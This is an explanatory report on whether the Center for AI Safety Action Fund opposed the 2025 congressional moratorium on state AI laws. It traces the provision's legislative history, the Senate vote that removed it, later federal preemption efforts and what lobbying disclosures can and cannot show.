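# The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

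## The proposed ban on state AI laws and the organisation

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS AF) is an American advocacy organisation that works on artificial intelligence policy. It shares a name and a cause with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and education nonprofit in San Francisco, but is a separate body with a different legal form. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill, H.R. 1, with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. This provision, the moratorium, was an attempt at preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

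CAIS AF has a reputation as an opponent of the moratorium. Checking this requires knowing what the moratorium proposed at each stage, because it kept changing. The text before the Senate at the end of June used a different legal mechanism from the text the House had passed. It also requires knowing which of the two similarly named organisations did what.

### What the House passed

The moratorium was in section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1*, which also gave the Department of Commerce money to replace ageing computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) barred every state, county and city from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after enactment. Legislatures could still pass such laws, but Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee,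 wrote in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that they were unlikely to do so.

The proposed ban covered much more than chatbots. It defined an automated decision system as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produced a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". Credit-scoring and tenant-screening tools fit that description.

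There were two ways out. A state could go on enforcing any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. It could also enforce a law that met a set of conditions:

- the law's primary purpose and effect was to clear legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline permits and similar procedures so as to ease its adoption;
- it imposed no substantive requirement on AI (on design, data handling, documentation, civil liability and so on), unless federal law imposed the requirement or a generally applicable law treated comparable non-AI systems the same way;
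- any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost and equal for AI and non-AI systems.

Because the drafters joined its conditions with "and", the clause on generally applicable laws might not have protected the ordinary consumer protection and civil rights statutes it appears to cover. Read literally, it would exempt a neutral consumer statute only if the statute's main purpose was also to facilitate AI, and hardly any consumer statute has that purpose. A court might have avoided that result by holding that a neutral statute does not "regulate" AI.

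The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the language on 14 May by 29 votes to 24, along party lines, according to the National Law Review. The exemption for criminal penalties came later. A committee spokesperson told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that it followed talks with consumer protection groups and dealt with the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material (*Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*). Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to strike the whole provision but lost in the Rules Committee. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

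About 1,000 state and local AI bills were in force or pending at the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. Cantwell's summary gives the most detailed list of laws at stake. She was a leading opponent and read the provision broadly, but most of her examples follow from its text. Colorado had passed a law requiring developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. California had laws on disclosing training data and labelling AI-generated content. Utah required some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with an AI. Seventeen states gave residents a right to opt out of automated profiling. Washington, Montana and Arizona had civil remedies against election deepfakes, which the exemption for criminal penalties would not have protected.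 Cantwell wrote only that the moratorium could preempt laws like Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects performers' voices against imitation.

Her list contains no law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. CAIS and CAIS AF focus particularly on those risks, so the laws they stood to lose were mainly ones that states had not yet enacted.

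### The money and the Byrd Rule

H.R. 1 was a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Under the Byrd Rule, a reconciliation bill can't include provisions that have no budgetary effect, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to their policy purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions comply.

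The House text was clearly vulnerable on this point. A non-budgetary provision can survive if it is a necessary term or condition of a budgetary one, but according to an analysis in Lawfare, it was hard to believe that a national ban on enforcing AI laws was a necessary condition of spending $500 million on the Commerce Department's own computers. The analysis also cited the parliamentarian's 2021 ruling against including a minimum wage increase, even though the Congressional Budget Office expected the increase to have large effects on the budget.

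Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, turned the moratorium into a funding condition. Under the Senate text of 5 June, states would give up enforcing their AI laws in exchange for federal money through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet access. The bill would add $500 million to BEAD, separate from the $500 million in the House bill for the Commerce Department itself. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains the redesign as a way around the Byrd Rule. It worked at first, and the parliamentarian cleared the provision around 21 June.

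Cruz described a voluntary bargain in which only states that wanted a share of the new $500 million had to pause their AI laws. A state could refuse and lose little, since the new money came to about 1.2 per cent of BEAD. But if the condition also applied to the original $42.45 billion, a state that refused could lose its whole broadband programme.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, analysed the text that the Commerce Committee released on 25 June in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). According to the analysis, the condition applied to amounts made available under "this section", which was the whole statute that created BEAD. The draft also allowed the Commerce Department to "deobligate" a state's grant, or cancel money already committed, if the state did not comply. It required every state to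 certify compliance in its regular BEAD reports, including states that wanted none of the new money. Washington had paid out very little of the $42.45 billion it had committed, so it could still cancel grants before states received the money.

The parliamentarian reopened her review. Cantwell told reporters that the drafters "had to re-write it", according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). On 27 June Senate Democrats announced that she had found the moratorium compliant with the Byrd Rule as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). New text followed the same day.

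Opponents disagreed about whether the draft solved the problem. The Center for American Progress thought it dealt with nearly every issue the think tank had raised, though some doubt remained. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, held that, as of the afternoon of 30 June, a court would still most likely read the condition as covering all of BEAD. They also objected that the draft flatly prohibited states from enforcing AI laws, and courts have read similar wording in other statutes as letting private companies sue. An AI company could then block a state law in court without any action by the Commerce Department. They argued that a grant can be conditioned on a state's promise not to enforce its laws, but not on a third party's right to sue the state.

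### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium from early on, largely out of concern for children's safety and her state's musicians. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a weaker version that would last five years and let states keep enforcing certain kinds of law, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, written from the supporters' side, treated the changes as real concessions.

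The listed laws were exempt only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025) objected to this condition in *The AI Moratorium*, published that same Sunday evening. They argued that the ELVIS Act is aimed at AI imitation, so almost all of its burden falls on AI companies, which very plausibly makes that burden disproportionate. On their reading, the laws Blackburn had bargained for would probably have failed the test.

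That argument rested partly on a comma, which they thought attached the burden test to the entire list and not just to its last item, "a body of common law". The clause as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* has no comma at that point, so this reason may be weaker than they thought. Their other reason is stronger. Common law is general by nature and unlikely to single out AI, so a burden test that applied only to common law would have had little effect. Either way, companies would have had grounds to litigate.

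Blackburn abandoned the deal less than a day after it was made. She said in a statement that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She was willing to accept preemption, but only after Congress passed federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law. Late on 30 June she joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to strike the provision. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-sponsored the amendment.

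### What 99 to 1 measures

The Senate began voting at 4:09 a.m. on 1 July and adopted the amendment at 4:24, according to the floor log in the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against. The amendment removed the $500 million along with the condition. Around noon the Senate passed H.R. 1 by 51 to 50, without the moratorium.

Cruz was one of the 99 senators who voted for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium, so the tally does not show that all 99 opposed the moratorium. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that he had just told the chamber that his deal with Blackburn would have "passed easily" and that President Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". With the deal gone, he withdrew the compromise and stopped fighting. He proposed adopting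 Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no tally, but Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn asked for a recorded vote.

Senators' positions a few days earlier are a better guide to the real division. Axios calculated on 27 June that if every Democrat voted to strike, four Republicans would have to join them. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, counts four Republicans, including Blackburn, who had spoken out against the provision from the start. Together with the Democrats, that makes 51 votes. If Blackburn had kept to her deal, the count would have dropped to 50, and an amendment fails on a tie, as three others did that night. This count is rough because it leaves out quieter opponents, possibly including Collins. Still, close to half the Senate was probably firmly opposed, and the outcome was in doubt until the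 last evening.

A lopsided vote suggests that the moratorium would have failed anyway and that no single opponent made a difference. Pressure from outside groups could more plausibly have mattered if the outcome depended on one or two senators, though that would not show which group's pressure did. Brown and O'Brien mention "AI safety advocates" among the critics but do not name an AI safety organisation.

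### CAIS and CAIS AF

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in 2022. It became widely known in May 2023 for a one-sentence statement, signed by leading researchers and company heads, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS describes itself in its website terms as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, a charity under the US tax code (Center for AI Safety, 2025). Donors to such a charity can deduct their gifts, but it may not make lobbying a substantial part of its work or support or oppose candidates for office.

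CAIS AF falls under section 501(c)(4), which covers "social welfare" organisations. These organisations may lobby without a set limit as long as the lobbying serves their stated purpose, and they may do some election work if it is not their main activity. Their donors get no tax deduction, and they generally do not have to disclose donors' names to the public. CAIS could also lawfully have spoken against the moratorium, or even lobbied against it within its limits, so a criticism attributed to "the Center for AI Safety" could have come from either organisation.

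Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a digest of the organisation's tax filings, lists 2023 as the year it was formed and reports two employees, revenue of $718,870 and expenses of $139,139 for that year. Those figures cover a start-up period and are a poor guide to its size in 2025. The digest describes the fund's purpose as promoting policy "at the federal and state levels".

On its website, the CAIS Action Fund describes itself as nonpartisan and puts national security first. It names four priorities: American leadership in chip manufacturing, the security of computing power, the prevention of malicious use of AI, and American leadership in global cooperation on safe AI. State law and preemption are not among them. The CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* lists Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff on Capitol Hill, as executive director, but the listing is undated and does not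 establish who ran the organisation in June 2025.

The best evidence that CAIS AF cared about state law is its co-sponsorship of California's SB 1047 in 2024. (In California, an outside group that promotes a bill can be its official sponsor.) The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans to prevent catastrophic harm. InfluenceWatch, a website of the conservative Capital Research Center, quotes a press release in which Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at CAIS AF, thanked the senators who had backed "this pioneering bill" and wrote that "California should be leading the way". The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

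The House moratorium would almost certainly have blocked enforcement of SB 1047 if Newsom had signed the bill. SB 1047 would have regulated AI models directly, imposed documentation duties on their developers and relied on civil penalties, which the moratorium's exemption for criminal provisions did not cover. CAIS AF therefore had a reason to oppose the moratorium in 2025, because it would have made any later law of this kind unenforceable for a decade.

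## What CAIS and its Action Fund said

No public statement by CAIS AF on the moratorium has been found from May, June or July 2025. The related material found from those months consists of an article by an outside author on a website that CAIS promotes, a CAIS newsletter about the Senate vote, and a remark that a CAIS adviser made to a reporter two weeks after the vote.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund may still have commented on the moratorium. It could have posted on X or written to a senator without anyone else reporting it. Its website lists media coverage, including older stories about state AI legislation, but in January 2026 the newest entry was from 6 March 2025, two months before the House took up the moratorium. The organisation had apparently stopped updating the list, so the lack of an entry on the moratorium is little evidence that it said nothing.

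The statements that CAIS AF did publish on its site concern federal policy. It endorsed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification for advanced AI chips to make them harder to smuggle into China. *Joining the ASAP Coalition* backs an initiative by two senators to speed up American science. Neither statement is dated, but they show that CAIS AF is willing to announce its support for federal measures.

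The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's stated aims gave it some stake in the moratorium. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* includes whistleblower protections for people who disclose AI security threats and "know-your-customer" reporting by providers of advanced models. States can write both kinds of rules, and the House text would probably have stopped them from enforcing any that applied specifically to AI. But most of the list (export controls, a chip registry, federal investment in chip factories) is a matter for the federal government.

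Nathan Calvin, a former CAIS AF employee who had spoken for it on SB 1047, later became general counsel of Encode, another AI policy group. His work there included "the push against federal preemption of state AI regulation". This may have contributed to CAIS AF's reputation, even though he had left the organization by then.

### An article, a newsletter and a remark

In *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, O'Donoghue (2025) argued that the moratorium would halt state efforts to protect children, hold developers accountable for discrimination and make AI companies more transparent, "all without supplying any federal standards in their place". The article appeared on 25 June 2025, six days before the vote, on AI Frontiers, a platform for expert commentary that CAIS advertises at the foot of its newsletter. Kristin O'Donoghue was a junior fellow at the Carnegie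 Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. AI Frontiers invites readers who disagree with an article to pitch their own, so publication there isn't an endorsement by CAIS, let alone CAIS AF.

CAIS itself covered the moratorium in the days after the vote, in issue 58 of its newsletter. *Senate Removes State AI Regulation Moratorium* is a short account of the Byrd Rule dispute, the Blackburn-Cruz deal and the vote. Its judgements are about politics. CAIS thought that limiting the condition to the new $500 million had "significantly weakened the moratorium". It also thought the provision could have struggled in the House, where the Republicans Marjorie Taylor Greene and Thomas Massie had come out against it. CAIS did not write in the issue that the Senate had made the right choice. The links at the end include one neutral sentence about O'Donoghue's article.

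CAIS also claimed no part in the outcome. By contrast, S&P Global (2025) reported on 15 July that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group working on many of the same issues, celebrated its lobbying against the moratorium. An organisation can lobby without publicising it, and a charity like CAIS has reasons to be discreet. But issue 58 does not mention that CAIS or CAIS AF had wanted the moratorium to fail.

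The S&P Global report also contains the clearest criticism of the moratorium by anyone with a role at either organisation. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston and a law and policy adviser to CAIS, said that state regulation was not "some unalloyed good". He said good laws would be better than bad ones, and one set better than fifty, but "that's not what the moratorium was offering." The report also identifies him as co-director of the Center for Law and AI Risk, and does not present his view as CAIS's position. He spoke two weeks after the Senate removed the provision, so his remark is not evidence of any effort to stop it.

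### A ban with no federal rules

O'Donoghue and Salib both objected that Congress would have taken away state rules without writing any of its own. The objection was common that summer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in the New York Times in early June that the ban would "tie the hands of state legislators" without a national plan, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. The Institute for Law & AI later wrote that the provision would have virtually eliminated targeted state AI regulation and "replaced it with nothing".

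O'Donoghue called the moratorium "a prohibition, not preemption", because Congress traditionally replaces the state laws it preempts with federal standards. When tobacco companies asked Congress in 1965 to preempt state rules on smoking, she noted, even they accepted that it would have to pass some rules of its own, and it required warning labels. She also rejected a comparison with the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet transactions for three years, because that act dealt with one narrow kind of tax, while the moratorium covered a whole sector.

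Her history is oversimplified, because Congress has sometimes barred state rules in order to leave a market alone. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating fares and routes while the federal government was giving up its own control of them. But her objection doesn't depend on what the provision is called. Congress decided after careful consideration that air fares needed no regulator, whereas it had held no hearings on the moratorium, according to O'Donoghue, and had not decided that AI needed no rules. "Nothing" is also a slight exaggeration, because existing federal law would still have applied to AI companies, though they would have had no new duties in exchange for ten years of protection from the states.

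Supporters had two main arguments. One was that dozens of different state laws would burden companies. Omaar's *A Moratorium on State AI Regulation Would Boost U.S. AI Competitiveness* cited more than a thousand AI bills introduced in the states in 2025. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, warned of "a parochial patchwork of rules" in the institute's *Senate one step closer to passing 10-year halt on state AI regulation*. The other argument was about China. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation wrote in ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025) that the United States was in a global race and should not "shackle" its AI companies with conflicting rules.

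O'Donoghue conceded part of the patchwork argument. Colorado and Utah required different disclosures, so a company operating in both needed two compliance processes, and the cost fell hardest on startups. She replied that she knew of no clear case in which a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once. Some proposals, like New York's, also spared small firms by covering only the largest frontier models. Her reply is a good answer to the claim that state laws conflict but a weaker one to the complaint about cost, since following fifty compatible sets of rules still costs more than following one. Both sides also used high numbers. Most bills introduced in state legislatures never become law, so Omaar's figure of a thousand overstates the burden. O'Donoghue's article warned that Congress would nullify "thousands of state AI rules", although the Washington Examiner had counted only about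 1,000 state and local bills in force or pending.

The patchwork argument supports a single national standard better than it supports a ban with no standard. Thierer preferred outright federal preemption to the provision before the Senate. Castro answered that the moratorium would give Congress "the space to craft a single, consistent framework". The central question in the dispute is whether Congress was likely to use the time, because if it was, the gap in regulation might have been short.

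There was little reason to expect Congress to pass a national framework during the moratorium. H.R. 1 set no deadline for one, and the moratorium would have given AI companies relief from state law at the start, so they would have had less to gain from a federal bill that also imposed duties on them. A supporter could fairly reply that years of state lawmaking had not moved Congress to act either, but without the moratorium the states would at least have had rules in the meantime.

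The argument about China depends on state laws slowing American developers enough to matter, and Castro's statement offered no evidence that they do. O'Donoghue accepted that a state could pass a law that damaged American competitiveness, but wrote that none had done so or was about to. CAIS AF shares Castro's premise that the United States must keep its lead over China, but it concentrates on hardware, especially American dependence on chip factories in Taiwan. Someone could agree with both the premise and this focus on hardware and still see no need for the moratorium.

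The National Conference of State Legislatures had a different complaint, calling the provision "a clear overreach that undermines cooperative federalism", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. That complaint could also apply to a federal law with strong standards. O'Donoghue and Salib did not oppose preemption as such. O'Donoghue defended the states as places to experiment, but she accepted that "some sort of preemption bill" might emerge from proper hearings. Salib went further, treating one good national law as better than what the states could offer.

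### The defence bill and the executive order

Preemption returned within months, when Senator Cruz included it in a legislative framework in September 2025, according to the Center for American Progress (2025). In November its supporters tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. A coalition letter of 19 November, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), urged congressional leaders to keep it out. On 3 December, Grande (2025) reported in *State AI Law Ban Cut From Defense Bill As Fight Continues* that the second-ranking House Republican had confirmed preemption was unlikely to make the bill but said it could resurface elsewhere.

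President Trump then bypassed Congress, signing an order on 11 December that told the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to take action against state AI laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, 2025). The order repeated the patchwork argument, citing "a patchwork of 50 different" regulatory regimes and calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026).

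There is no known CAIS AF statement on either attempt, but CAIS covered both in its newsletter. Issue 66, *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* (2025), described "a revived push to preempt state AI regulations". The next issue, *Trump’s preemption executive order*, explained that the order could not override state laws by itself, but directed a task force under the Attorney General to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to declare states with offending laws ineligible for federal broadband funding. The order also directed White House advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state rules, except those on child safety, AI infrastructure, states' own use of AI and some other areas. CAIS did not name frontier safety among the protected areas.

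CAIS described the order's goal as a "single, unspecified, federal framework". The word "unspecified" comes close to the objection Salib and O'Donoghue had made, but CAIS didn't develop it. Its sharpest comments were about the states. It headed one passage "Continued state efforts increasingly polarize AI safety" and called 2025 "a year of high effort and low yield", in which major bills used up time and political capital "only to be vetoed or passed in diluted form". It added that the public battles had "further hardened industry and White House opposition".

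The heading is a complaint about tactics, not support for preemption. CAIS also described the industry's strong push against state laws, so the heading may be shorthand for the point that the two sides had provoked each other. But an organisation that wanted to rally people behind state AI laws is unlikely to have written it this way. By the end of 2025, CAIS seems to have doubted that pursuing state laws was worth the political downsides.

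CAIS's example was New York's RAISE Act, which would require AI companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. CAIS feared that Governor Kathy Hochul would veto it, but she did not. By June 2026, New York and California had frontier safety laws, and the Illinois legislature had passed one. Several of these were weaker than their first drafts, so they only partly contradict what CAIS wrote about low yield.

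### The three-year draft of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was the first detailed proposal before Congress of roughly the kind Salib had found missing. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have preempted for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on the use of AI.

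In return, the draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It defined these as foreseeable and material risks of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also covered incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification organisations, which are outside auditors of AI safety.

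Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that AI safety groups split over the bill. Some thought the chance to build up federal oversight quickly justified the loss of state powers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal frontier safety framework anyone had proposed, but still "net-negative as written" because it preempted too much.

ARI's response to the 2026 draft shows how little one can infer from the arguments of 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) conceded that June that preemption would "in principle help to facilitate consistent rules". After the Senate vote, its president, Brad Carson, criticised the moratorium for freezing state laws "without a serious replacement". Yet when the 2026 draft proposed a replacement, Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor under state legislation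 into a federal ceiling. An opponent of the bare ban could find a particular replacement too weak, or its preemption too broad. We therefore can't infer from Salib's remark whether he would have supported the 2026 draft, and we can infer even less about CAIS AF's position.

Neither Roll Call nor Transformer named CAIS or CAIS AF on either side, and there is no known statement by either organisation on the draft. CAIS was still publishing its newsletter every two or three weeks. The 17 June issue, *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, led with the release of a new model and Anthropic's call for an option to pause AI development. None of the twelve headlines in the *AI Safety Newsletter* archive from then until late November 2026 mentions preemption. CAIS often puts smaller news in a list of links at the end of an issue, so an issue may still have mentioned it briefly.

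Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption when they introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would bar states from imposing "substantive obligations" on model developers in areas such as catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026). The moratorium had mostly threatened laws on other subjects, but the FRONTIER Act would displace state law in the same field as SB 1047, which CAIS AF had co-sponsored. CAIS AF has no known public position on the FRONTIER Act.

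## What the lobbying reports show

CAIS AF could have lobbied against the moratorium without announcing it. Organisations that lobby Congress must disclose their lobbying every quarter, so the best evidence of private opposition would be CAIS AF's report for April to June 2025. CAIS AF registered to lobby in September 2023, and a secondary source puts its federal lobbying for 2025 at about $420,000. Neither fact shows that it lobbied on the moratorium, and no confirmed filing shows that it did.

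### How a lobbying report works

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 applies to organisations that employ their own lobbyists and to firms that lobby for clients. An organisation reports its expenses, while a firm reports its income from each client. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying over three months, so a director who telephoned one senator about the moratorium would not count.

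The law also exempts small sums. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica gives the limits as $3,000 a quarter for each client of a lobbying firm and $13,000 for an organisation with in-house lobbyists. Adjustments for inflation had raised them to $3,500 and $16,000 by 2025.

The reporting form, reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025), has one line for the quarter's total, which filers estimate in good faith and round to the nearest $10,000. For each general issue area they select, such as defence or science, filers list the specific issues, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the people who did the lobbying, but not the members of Congress they spoke to. They don't divide the total between issues, so readers can't work out from a report how much an organisation spent on one bill.

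Filers do not have to disclose which side they took on an issue. Some do anyway. One filer's report for the second quarter of 2025, reproduced on congress.wiki's *2025 second_quarter Filing*, lists "Support for funding the Army AI Integration Center". But a filer can also lawfully write "provisions related to" a subject, so an opponent and a supporter of the moratorium could have submitted identical entries.

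Filers are supposed to give bill numbers where practicable, but the level of detail varies a lot. One entry in ProPublica's database reads only "Issues related to mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence". That description might cover lobbying on the moratorium or almost anything else an AI safety group does.

Entries can also be out of date. In April 2025 a lobbying firm filed a report for the American Security Fund, an unrelated organisation, that listed many AI bills, including the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023. Those bills had expired in January 2025 with the previous Congress. The firm may have copied the list from an earlier quarter. A second-quarter entry on H.R. 1 is better evidence of current work, because the moratorium only became part of the bill in May, leaving no older entry to copy.

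The second quarter ended on 30 June, a few hours before the Senate removed the moratorium, so nearly all lobbying on it belongs in the reports for that quarter. A mention of "preemption" in a third- or fourth-quarter report could concern Cruz's September framework or the attempt to pass preemption through the defence bill. In any quarter, an entry that mentions only H.R. 1 is weak evidence of lobbying on the moratorium, because the bill was a huge package of tax and spending measures, so the useful entries are those that also mention AI or state law.

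Searching for the word "preemption" can also mislead. *Feeling the Elephant*, cainhillier's analysis of lobbying disclosures on AI policy, found that nearly all the filings matched to federal preemption of state AI rules were irrelevant. Preemption of state AI laws became prominent only in mid-2025, and most earlier filings that used the term concerned financial institutions.

### The $420,000 figure for CAIS AF

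The figure comes from Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. It divides the total into $310,000 that CAIS AF spent in-house and $110,000 for Michael Best, a law and lobbying firm. The entry's notes describe the numbers as verified from Senate records, but the site's automated check in April 2026 marked the claim "unverifiable". The link given as evidence led to an empty search form for the Senate database rather than a filing, so the check neither confirmed nor contradicted the figure.

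Even if both figures are right, the total may be too high because it may count the outside firm's fees twice. An organisation with in-house lobbyists is supposed to include payments to outside firms in its own reported expenses, and the firms report the same money as income. If CAIS AF followed that rule, its $310,000 already included the $110,000 for Michael Best, and its federal lobbying for the year came to about $310,000.

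To calculate their lobbying spending, filers can use the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definitions or, if eligible, those in the tax code, which cover some lobbying of state governments. ProPublica warns that some organisations include state lobbying that doesn't belong in a federal report. CAIS AF had worked on state legislation in California the year before, so its method would affect how much of its reported total was for federal lobbying.

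Either total is plausible given CAIS AF's revenue in its first year. A yearly total covers four quarters, though, and the moratorium was before Congress for about six weeks. CAIS AF also had other issues to lobby on, including the Chip Security Act and the export controls on its list of priorities, so the total doesn't show how much, if any, it spent lobbying Congress on state AI laws.

No breakdown by quarter is confirmed. It is also unconfirmed who lobbied for CAIS AF in 2025, which chambers they contacted, and whether they listed H.R. 1, the moratorium or preemption. CAIS AF's own second-quarter report and any report Michael Best filed on its behalf for that period would settle this. Both would be in the Senate's public database. Until someone checks them, the $420,000 shouldn't be cited as money spent against the moratorium.

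Anyone searching that database also has to avoid several organisations with similar names:

- The American Security Fund is the client of a different lobbying firm, Allegiance Strategies, which reported $30,000 in income for the third quarter of 2025, according to a filing from the U.S. Senate (2025).
- The Center for AI Policy ran its own three-person lobbying operation and spent $74,165 in the second quarter, according to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying.
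- The Alliance for Secure AI Action's registration took effect only on 27 October 2025, almost four months after the Senate vote.
- The Center for AI and Digital Policy is another separate organisation, with no connection to CAIS AF beyond the resemblance in name.

The Center for AI Policy's filings are the easiest to mistake for CAIS AF's, because it also lobbied on extreme risks from AI. Its eight filings since the start of 2024 total $531,720 in spending.

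### What Encode disclosed

Encode, which Nathan Calvin joined after leaving CAIS AF, did report lobbying on the moratorium. In its second-quarter report, filed on 21 July 2025, Encode reported total expenses of $50,000 (U.S. Senate, 2025). It named two lobbyists, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, and listed H.R. 1 under two of its four issue areas.

The "Government Issues" entry lists Gandhi as lobbying the Senate on the bill's provisions about "federal-state artificial intelligence governance, digital infrastructure grants, and preemption of state technology laws". The grants are probably a reference to the Senate's BEAD condition. Encode listed the preemption of state AI legislation under "Science/Technology", with Billen as the lobbyist and both chambers as the contacts. That entry also covers the Take It Down Act, a law against non-consensual intimate images, so Billen may not have discussed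 the moratorium with both chambers.

Encode also reported lobbying on the annual defence bill, including a Pentagon research programme on AI reliability and a proposal for some defence purchasing rules to address the risk of weapons of mass destruction. It listed the Take It Down Act a second time, under law enforcement. The $50,000 covers everything in the report, so the share spent on H.R. 1 could be most of it or very little.

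Encode's opposition to the moratorium is clear only from its public campaign against federal preemption. Its lobbying entries on H.R. 1 don't show whether it supported or opposed the provision.

An entry like Encode's in CAIS AF's own report would establish that CAIS AF had lobbied on the moratorium, which nothing else on record does. It would not show which side CAIS AF took. Opposition would be by far the most likely position, because CAIS AF sponsored SB 1047, but an organisation focused on catastrophic risk could also have asked for something narrower, such as an exemption for frontier safety laws.

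If CAIS AF's second-quarter report does not mention H.R. 1, that would be evidence against its having fought the moratorium in Congress. Encode, a small organisation in the same field and under the same rules, named the bill. The omission would not be conclusive, since CAIS AF might have described its lobbying vaguely or relied on staff who did too little lobbying to count as lobbyists. But it would be hard to reconcile with a major lobbying effort.

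### How much the companies spent

Technology companies spent far more than either group. Axios (2025) and Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025) collected figures from the second-quarter reports. The table compares some of them with those for Encode and the Center for AI Policy. Anthropic's figure is the amended one listed by LegiList, a database of lobbying filings, and is $10,000 higher than Axios' figure.

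| Organisation | Reported lobbying, April to June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million |
| Recording Industry Association of America | $1.9 million |
| Anthropic | $920,000 |
| Andreessen Horowitz (venture capital firm) | $790,000 |
| Motion Picture Association | $690,000 |
| OpenAI | $620,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | $74,165 |
| Encode | $50,000 |

Meta's total was more than a hundred times Encode's. But these sums cover everything the organisations lobbied on, and for most of them AI was one subject among many. Google's list for the quarter included online advertising, piracy, digital trade and European competition policy. ByteDance lobbied against the law that threatened to ban TikTok. The film and music associations both lobbied on the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital imitations of people's voices and likenesses.

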